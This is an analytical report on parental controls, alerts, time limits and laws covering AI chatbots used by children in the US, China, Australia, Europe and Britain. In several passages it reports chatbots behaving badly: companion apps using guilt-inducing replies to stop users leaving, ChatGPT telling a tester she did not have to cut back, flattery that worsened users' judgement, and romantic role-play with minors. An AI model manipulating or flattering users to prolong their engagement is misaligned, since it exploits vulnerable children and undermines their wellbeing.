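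All four accounts sent the same questions, but two parents received alerts within 15 minutes and two never received any. What the teenager wrote therefore can't explain the difference. Regional rules, a technical fault or different judgements by reviewers might, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which. The fast alerts also cast doubt on the institute's suggestion that alerts depend on weeks of history, unless OpenAI changed the system between the two tests.

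Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate. Two of the four produced an alert, which is consistent with a true alert rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent for such accounts. The test also can't show that American parents are worse served than British ones, because it used only one account per country.

The group claims that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That seems too strong. Few parents would want a separate message for each of 30 questions, so it makes more sense to count alerts by account than by prompt. OpenAI's published descriptions also don't promise alerts about drugs, the subject of a third of the questions. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is harder to excuse because OpenAI had announced them two months earlier, though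 the institute did receive one on a paid account.

OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. Inconsistent testing would affect how ChatGPT ranks against its rivals, but it doesn't explain why two accounts produced no alerts. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by letting an independent tester run a few hundred linked accounts and publishing how many alerts arrived, how quickly they arrived, and how many flagged chats OpenAI's reviewers dismissed.

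### What parents and teenagers describe

Only about 43 percent of the Australian parents whose children used a companion chatbot knew about it, which means many parents have no reason to look for these controls. The forum study by Berkane and colleagues, published in September 2026, shows more about how parents find out and what they do next.

The researchers collected 3.2 million posts from six parenting forums and two teenage forums on Reddit, written between January 2023 and July 2026. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these down to 1,628 posts about young people using AI for company, role-play or emotional support, excluding posts about homework alone. They developed 20 categories by reading posts, then used a second language model to apply them to the full set. The second model agreed fairly well with human coders on the three common parental strategies,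 with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.69.

Parents seemed much less familiar with companion apps than teenagers did. They named a companion app in 24 percent of their posts, compared with 49 percent of teenagers' posts. The two groups named assistants about equally often. The exception among companion apps was PolyBuzz, which parents named more often than teenagers did, typically after finding messages on a child's phone.

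The two groups agreed more about attachment, which came up as a risk in 19 percent of teenagers' posts and 16 percent of parents' posts. One teenager reported using a chatbot for about forty hours over two days without eating or sleeping. Both groups also worried about chatbots replacing human contact, but parents mostly feared that their child would stop confiding in them, while teenagers also described drifting away from friends and partners. Teenagers often wrote about loneliness, which parents rarely mentioned.

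| What the parent did | Posts (of 139) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | 54 | Blocking Character.AI, or allowing a ten-year-old 15 minutes of ChatGPT a day |
| Monitored use | 51 | Reading chat logs, or keeping the computer in a shared room |
| Discussed rules or risks | 44 | Explaining that chatbots make mistakes |
| Joined in | 4 | Trying a chatbot alongside a child of nearly four |

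Restriction leads only narrowly, and with so few posts, the order of the first three could easily be chance. It is much clearer that joining in is rare among them. Berkane and colleagues' point about visible traces helps explain the pattern, since blocking an app is an obvious response to finding explicit messages. A parent can join in only after learning that the child uses a chatbot, and a teenager is unlikely to confide in a companion chatbot with a parent sitting next to her. Parents who enjoy making up stories with a child and a chatbot may also see no reason to ask a forum for advice.

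### Restricting and discussing

Researchers use the term "parental mediation" for what parents do about a child's media use. Restrictive mediation means setting limits, and active mediation means talking with the child about what they do. Most of the evidence predates chatbots, and it doesn't clearly favour talking over setting limits.

*Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2008) surveyed 1,511 children and 906 parents in Britain. Teenagers whose parents restricted online contact with other people encountered fewer risks. Sharing and discussing the child's internet use, which was more popular with parents, was not linked to fewer risks. *Maximizing Opportunities and Minimizing Risks for Children Online* (Livingstone and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 6,400 parents in eight European countries. Restriction was associated with fewer risks but also fewer opportunities,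 such as learning and creative activities, while more supportive parenting was associated with more of both.

These are correlations, and parents also respond to trouble. A mother who has just found sexual messages will probably talk to her son about them, which would make talking look harmful in a survey. Restriction may look better than it is if strictly supervised children are less willing to admit what they have seen.

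For chatbots, restriction makes most sense where the harm comes from the time spent, such as lost sleep. It also makes sense for young children and companion apps, because a seven-year-old loses little by not having an AI friend. It works less well for a teenager's emotional reliance, since removing the chatbot doesn't address whatever led her to it. Of these methods, only talking with her can reveal what she gets from the chats, and it seems to be uncommon. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

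### When telling a parent is a risk

Teenagers can have good reasons for keeping a conversation from their parents. One of the forum posts describes how a chatbot helped a young person recognise that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. They might never have started that conversation if a parent could have read it.

Monitoring could put some children in danger from their own parents. An alert about self-harm could reach a father who is hitting the child, and a transcript could reveal a boy's sexuality to a family that would throw him out. The sexually diverse teenagers in the Australian survey used companions more than other teenagers and told them more secrets, so monitoring could expose some of the children whom exposure would harm most.

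OpenAI's design offers limited protection to a child who is at risk from a parent. The parent doesn't see the chat, and the teenager can end the link between their accounts. But the parent is notified when she ends it, which may cause trouble, and even an alert with no details can lead the parent to interrogate her. When the chat suggests abuse at home, reviewers could hold back the alert and contact a child protection service instead. They would sometimes misjudge the family, since an angry teenager may describe an ordinary father as abusive. Letting her name another adult in advance to receive alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help in some of these cases.

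### Limits, summaries, alerts and transcripts

| What the parent has | What it can help with | What it misses | Cost to the child's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Late nights and long sessions | Harm in a short chat | Low |
| Summary of time or topics | A change in habits | Danger under a harmless heading | Moderate |
| Alert | A crisis that the software recognises | Distress in unusual words, and bad advice to a calm child | Low until an alert goes out |
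| Full transcript | Almost anything the parent reads and understands | Deleted chats and chats on other services | High |

Few parents could keep up with full transcripts, though these seem to give the most complete view. If a child and a chatbot together produce a hundred words a minute, a three-hour session comes to 18,000 words, which would take an hour and a half to read. A parent who read it all might still miss the child's emotional reliance on the chatbot, because each message about a quarrel with a friend looks ordinary on its own. A teenager who knows her mother reads the transcripts can also switch to another chatbot.

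A summary of how much time a child spends chatting, like Character.AI's weekly email to parents, is probably the most underrated option. A father who learns that his daughter spent 14 hours with one character has a reason to ask how she is, and she can decide how much to tell him. Topic summaries are less useful unless they are specific, since "health" could mean a sprained ankle or an eating disorder.

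The right combination of controls depends a good deal on age. Parents of a nine-year-old can reasonably approve every app, sit nearby and read the chats, as long as the child knows. For most 16-year-olds, Quiet Hours, a weekly total and an alert for emergencies would give a parent enough to act on while leaving the conversations private. A parent with good reason to fear for a child's life may need to see more for a time, preferably with a clinician's advice.

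## Laws and investigations in the United States and abroad

Until recently, time limits, alerts and break reminders were optional for companies to offer and for parents to use. Legislators have started to require some of them. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts American bills by what they require instead of by state, and the same approach works for rules that affect long sessions. The table includes laws that have passed but don't take effect until 2027.

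| Duty | Examples already law | Proposed in the US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to a machine | California, New York, Washington, China, EU | GUARD Act |
| Suggest breaks or limit time | California, China | SAFE BOTS Act |
| Follow a protocol in a crisis | California, New York, Oregon, China | KIDS Act |
| Prevent sexual or manipulative behaviour | California, Australia, China | GUARD Act |
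| Check ages | California, Colorado, Australia, China | GUARD Act |
| Keep minors out | China, for virtual partners and relatives | GUARD Act, for all companions |

### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker markets it, so it probably covers some assistants as well as companions. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

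California's *SB 243* requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user "at least every three hours" of continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People can sue over violations. Because the duties towards minors depend on what the company knows, a company that never asks users their age may owe minors little.

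On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it even though Raine's parents are suing the company. OpenAI said the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

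From 1 July 2027, companies that admit under-18s must apply these default settings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

- A single continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on one company's chatbots.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company can leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards.

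Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so the time limits will apply even to children whose parents have never heard of the chatbot, provided the company knows the user is a child. But the law doesn't define how long a pause must be to end a "continuous" session, so a child might be able to stop for five minutes and start another hour. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on ChatGPT and then two on Gemini.

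If the law classes an assistant as a companion chatbot, an hour of algebra counts toward the time limits just as an hour of role-play does. A pupil who needs a third hour the night before an exam will have to ask a parent, switch to another chatbot or claim to be an adult.

Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. Researchers and testers have recorded several of these behaviours. For example, ChatGPT told a tester whose friends thought she used it too much that she didn't have to stop. A lawyer could argue that this reply discouraged a break.

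When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets the company either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents. The company should not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception partly addresses the worry about alerts reaching an abusive parent, but the company still has to work out which parents are dangerous. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

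#### A six-month gap

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. The replacement duties don't start until 1 July, so on a plain reading, no California law will require break reminders for children between those dates. The gap seems to be a drafting mistake. Companies will probably keep their current reminders, since they will soon need stricter ones.

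The duty to determine users' ages has no such delay. Companies must either determine users' ages or give every user the child protections. Eichen and Leong note that many other state chatbot laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors.

#### Audits and penalties

Outside auditors must check a company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with revenue below $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, which tend to come from small companies. So the first audits will mainly examine the makers of large assistants, while some of the apps with the most romantic role-play go unaudited. Companies must publish summaries of the audits, but the full reports they give to the attorney general will be confidential.

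Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to apply the one-hour limit to 10,000 children could owe as much as $50 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a girl who only slept badly after a four-hour chat would have difficulty winning.

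### Other states

New York's law took effect first, in November 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general enforces the law. Unlike SB 243, it doesn't require the notice to suggest a break.

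According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. The twelve include both Republican and Democratic states. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) names Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington among the states that acted in 2026, and describes common provisions such as crisis protocols and limits on sexual content and simulated romance with minors. Washington's law, like New York's, requires a reminder every three hours.

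Colorado's 2026 law stands out for requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The state published draft regulations in August, and Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same methods will meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

Some states instead regulate chatbots that offer therapy. ITIF, the Washington think tank that opposes universal age checks, describes laws in Illinois and Nevada that govern the use of AI in licensed mental health care. It prefers a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental health chatbots. Such laws may do little for a teenager who tells an ordinary assistant that she feels hopeless, because the assistant doesn't claim to be a therapist.

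State attorneys general can also use older consumer protection laws, as they have in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. The new statutes give them a more specific duty to enforce, and it is easier to prove that a chatbot failed to show a required reminder than that a company's promise of safety was misleading.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The most restrictive federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18, require age verification, and make all chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots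 Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June.

Other bills would leave children more access:

- **SAFE BOTS Act.** This bill would require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to have mental health safeguards, with "mandatory breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use", as IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it. It is part of the KIDS Act, a larger package on children's online safety that the House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved.
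- **CHATBOT Act.** Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and memory. ITIF objects that the bill would also have companies collect logs of children's conversations.
- **CHAT Act 2.0.** The original bill would have let minors use companions only if a parent registered the account. The July 2026 version relies on users to report their own age and requires protective settings and a parent's contact details for minors.

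The changes to the CHAT Act show how hard it is to protect children while preserving privacy. Relying on self-reported age avoids collecting identity documents from millions of adults, but a 14-year-old can get around the protections by typing a false birth year.

The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. Such orders compel companies to answer but don't accuse them of breaking the law. The commission took almost four years to complete a similar study of social media and video services, which it began in December 2020 and published in September 2024. At that pace, the report on chatbots would come out in 2029, by which time the products would have changed substantially. Publishing just a summary of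 session lengths sooner would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

### China

China's rules on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI that simulates a personality and provides ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude learning and education services, work assistants and question-and-answer tools that don't provide such interaction. China has therefore tried to separate companionship from homework, a distinction California's time limits don't make.

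The rules are strictest for minors:

- No company may offer a minor a virtual partner or a virtual family member.
- Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this kind.
- Companies must identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of reality.
- Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

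When a user of any age asks to leave, a company must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would prohibit the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Unlike a break reminder, which prompts a child to leave, it makes leaving easier for a child who has already decided to.

Chinese authorities softened their rules on AI companions before finalising them. The December 2025 draft required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Under the final rules, the company must intervene when a user's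 life is in danger and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Emotional interaction is difficult to define precisely enough for software to apply. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed that a conversation should count if it meets two of three criteria: the software is recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. This test could cover more than companion chatbots. A maths tutoring chatbot that detected a pupil's frustration and offered an easier hint would meet the first two criteria without trying to befriend the pupil. The exclusion for education would presumably exempt the tutor, but it might not exempt a general assistant that did the same.

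China's fines are much smaller than California's. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm. But the authorities can stop a company from registering new users or order it to stop offering the service. App stores must check that companion apps have completed the required safety assessments before listing them. These measures probably matter more to a company than the fines.

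### Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia's industry codes, in force since 9 March 2026, focus on content. A service whose chatbot could give children sexual material, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must take steps to prevent it, including age checks where the risk requires them. The online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces the codes, and a court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes set no limit on how long a child may chat, so they would not cover an all-night conversation about a teenager's friends.

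The survey by Herbert and colleagues took place in February and March 2026, just as the codes were starting, so it could serve as a baseline. If eSafety repeats the survey with the same questions, a fall in sexual conversations would suggest that the codes are working, though companies' own changes could also cause a fall.

Italy used privacy law against a companion chatbot in February 2023, when its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check and posed risks to children. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding that it had processed data without a proper legal basis and had lacked effective age verification. Using an existing law let the regulator act within days in an emergency, but the fine took two more years. The case concerned data and age checks more than the effects of long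 conversations.

Italy restricts children's access to AI more than most countries do. Its 2025 AI law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, whether for homework or companionship.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could in principle cover a companion that manipulates a lonely 13-year-old into continuing to chat, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the actual or likely harm, and there is little evidence on children. Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of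 16 for AI companions and social media, with parents able to allow use from 13.

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover some chatbots that only talk one-to-one, but it does cover apps where people share characters they have made, because users can encounter one another's content. A 14-year-old could have the same conversation on both kinds of service and be protected by the Act on only one. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people in Britain use companions and what this could mean for online safety. The paper can inform a change in the law but doesn't place any duties on companies.

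### Where the two- and three-hour marks come from

Several governments have picked a number of hours, but none of the numbers has a clear basis in research on children.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required chatbots to disclose that they were artificial before any interaction and again every three hours, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law added a suggestion to take a break at the same interval. Three hours may be a sensible interval for repeating that a chatbot is a machine, since users are unlikely to forget this within an hour, but that doesn't make it the right time to suggest that a child stop.

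Gluck and Fryc found that disclosure requirements in American bills range from every 30 minutes to once a day. The intervals would probably be more similar if research supported a particular one.

China's two-hour interval probably comes from the country's rules on video games. Singer and Sheehan describe the new rules as the first time China has applied to AI the tools it uses against youth internet addiction. They compare the Chinese and Californian reminder intervals but cite no research for either. The scope of the Chinese reminder also seems to have narrowed. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025), the draft would have required that users be told they were dealing with AI at two-hour intervals, or when they showed signs of overdependence. Latham & Watkins list the final two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who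 show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. If regulators read it that way, a child would have to show such signs before the reminder applied.

The differences are clearest for a teenager who starts chatting at 10 pm and doesn't stop:

| Rule | When it takes effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | 11 pm | The session ends, unless a parent has changed the limit |
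| China | Midnight | A reminder of how long she has chatted, if she shows signs of dependence |
| SB 243 | 1 am | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| New York | 1 am | A reminder that the chatbot isn't human |

No law in the table depends on the time of day, even though lost sleep is the simplest argument that long sessions are harmful. California's current reminder appears after a fixed number of hours, so a teenager who went to sleep at a quarter to one could lose a good deal of sleep without ever seeing it. A reminder at bedtime would address this harm more directly.

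Few children seem to chat long enough to reach these marks. According to OpenAI, less than 2 percent of teenagers on ChatGPT chat for more than three hours straight, so SB 243's reminder probably affects only a small minority of them. In the Aura records, the mean was so low that fewer than 2 percent of users can have averaged two hours of typing a day. A shorter limit will affect more children, but nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions last between one and three hours, which is the most important figure for judging Adam's Law.

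The limits could matter much more on companion apps. Character.AI reported in its filings that use averaged about two hours a day. If that average applied to children who use companion apps, a typical child would be at the daily limit under Adam's Law and might never see a three-hour reminder.

The reminders still serve a purpose because a long session can be dangerous. But because long sessions are rare, a law based only on duration will miss most of the conversations in which a chatbot gives bad advice, as it might have missed those in the Habib case.

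#### Whether the rules work

The chatbot laws are too recent to have produced good evidence about their effects. California's SB 243 has been in force for eleven months and China's rules for less than five. OpenAI's figure on break reminders isn't good evidence of their effects either, because it lacks a comparison group.

In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The data didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. Teenagers could also have played on their parents' accounts, and they could get around limits on chatbots in the same way.

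When Adam's Law takes effect, researchers will be able to run a better test by comparing teenagers' sessions in California with those in states without a time limit, before and after July 2027. If the law works as intended, many sessions that would have lasted two hours will end at one, and company logs would show this within weeks. But each log covers only one service, so a teenager who moved from ChatGPT to an unregulated companion at 11 pm would appear as a success in OpenAI's figures. Researchers would need device records or sleep measurements from the same teenagers to tell whether they had stopped or switched services.

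SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That count alone can't show whether safeguards are improving, because it also rises when more people use a chatbot. The office would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral.

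### Bans, design rules and parental choice

Supporters of a ban emphasize the worst cases. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, praised the GUARD Act as a response to addiction, suicide and violence that it attributes to dangerously designed products. Parents of children who died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote. A ban would also spare regulators from deciding how much flattery is too much or whether a character's sadness at a goodbye was manipulative, because the company would have to keep minors off the product altogether.

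Deciding which products to ban is difficult because teenagers use ChatGPT for both schoolwork and company. A ban that covers it would take away homework help, while one that exempts it would leave many children with the chatbot they use as a companion. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. A narrower ban on particular behaviour, such as romantic role-play with a minor, avoids much of this problem because it can apply to any chatbot without taking away homework help.

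ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill would infringe on free speech and exclude parents from the decision. It also argues that some companions can help minors by acting as tutors, coaches or therapists. There is only weak evidence that companions help children in these ways, or that they harm them. But a ban would treat a 17-year-old whose parents approve of a carefully designed companion the same as a nine-year-old secretly using an explicit one.

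In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban. Since any language model can occasionally produce a harmful reply, few companies could have been sure of meeting that standard. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" against listed behaviours, so a company can comply without guaranteeing that its chatbot will never show them.

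#### Rules borrowed from social media

More broadly, ITIF complains that legislators have applied ineffective social media rules to chatbots, citing age checks for all users, content restrictions, warning labels, time limits and talk of addiction. There is some truth in the claim that these measures came from social media regulation. On the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, he also signed a law requiring social media companies either to stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll or to keep under-16s off their platforms entirely.

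The criticism is more convincing for some rules than for others. ITIF argues that most users click past labels and that children don't always understand them. That fits Jayathilake and Ma's finding that some children treat a chatbot as if it had feelings even when they know it is a program.

ITIF warns that children will get around time limits by opening extra accounts or borrowing a friend's, and that the limits may violate the constitutional protection of speech. Evasion is likely, but it doesn't make a limit useless. The argument about addiction proves less than ITIF suggests, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot until one in the morning loses sleep even if she isn't addicted in the medical sense.

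ITIF's argument is weakest on sycophancy. It cites research in which users preferred flattering models even when these gave bad advice, and concludes that users are most likely to enjoy affirming language in a safe system. That may be true, but it doesn't show that flattery is good for them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery left adults less willing to make up after a quarrel. ITIF has a point about vague wording. It criticised a version of SB 1119 that would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, and the final law refers to excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context". That is somewhat clearer, though companies and courts may still disagree about how much praise a correct homework answer deserves.

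#### What parents can decide

ITIF would rely more on parents, who know their child's maturity and can choose stricter or looser settings. It also accepts several duties for companies, including crisis referrals and a device setting that identifies the user as a child. Newsom argued the opposite when he announced the California laws, saying parents "can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms behind the products.

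The surveys and tests give Newsom's argument more support than ITIF's, at least for children whose parents aren't involved. Many parents don't know that their child uses a companion, so they can't adjust its settings. But parents who pay attention can make judgments that can't be written into a statute, such as whether a long session is a creative hobby or a sign that their child has stopped seeing friends.

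Adam's Law combines strict defaults with parental controls. The defaults protect children whose parents do nothing, and parents who link an account can relax or tighten them. This disadvantages teenagers who can't or don't want to involve a parent, including those with the best reasons for keeping their conversations private. A 17-year-old who confides in a chatbot because her father is violent will keep the one-hour limit unless she asks him to lift it. Letting a school counsellor or another trusted adult change the setting would help her, but the law allows only a parent or legal guardian to do so.
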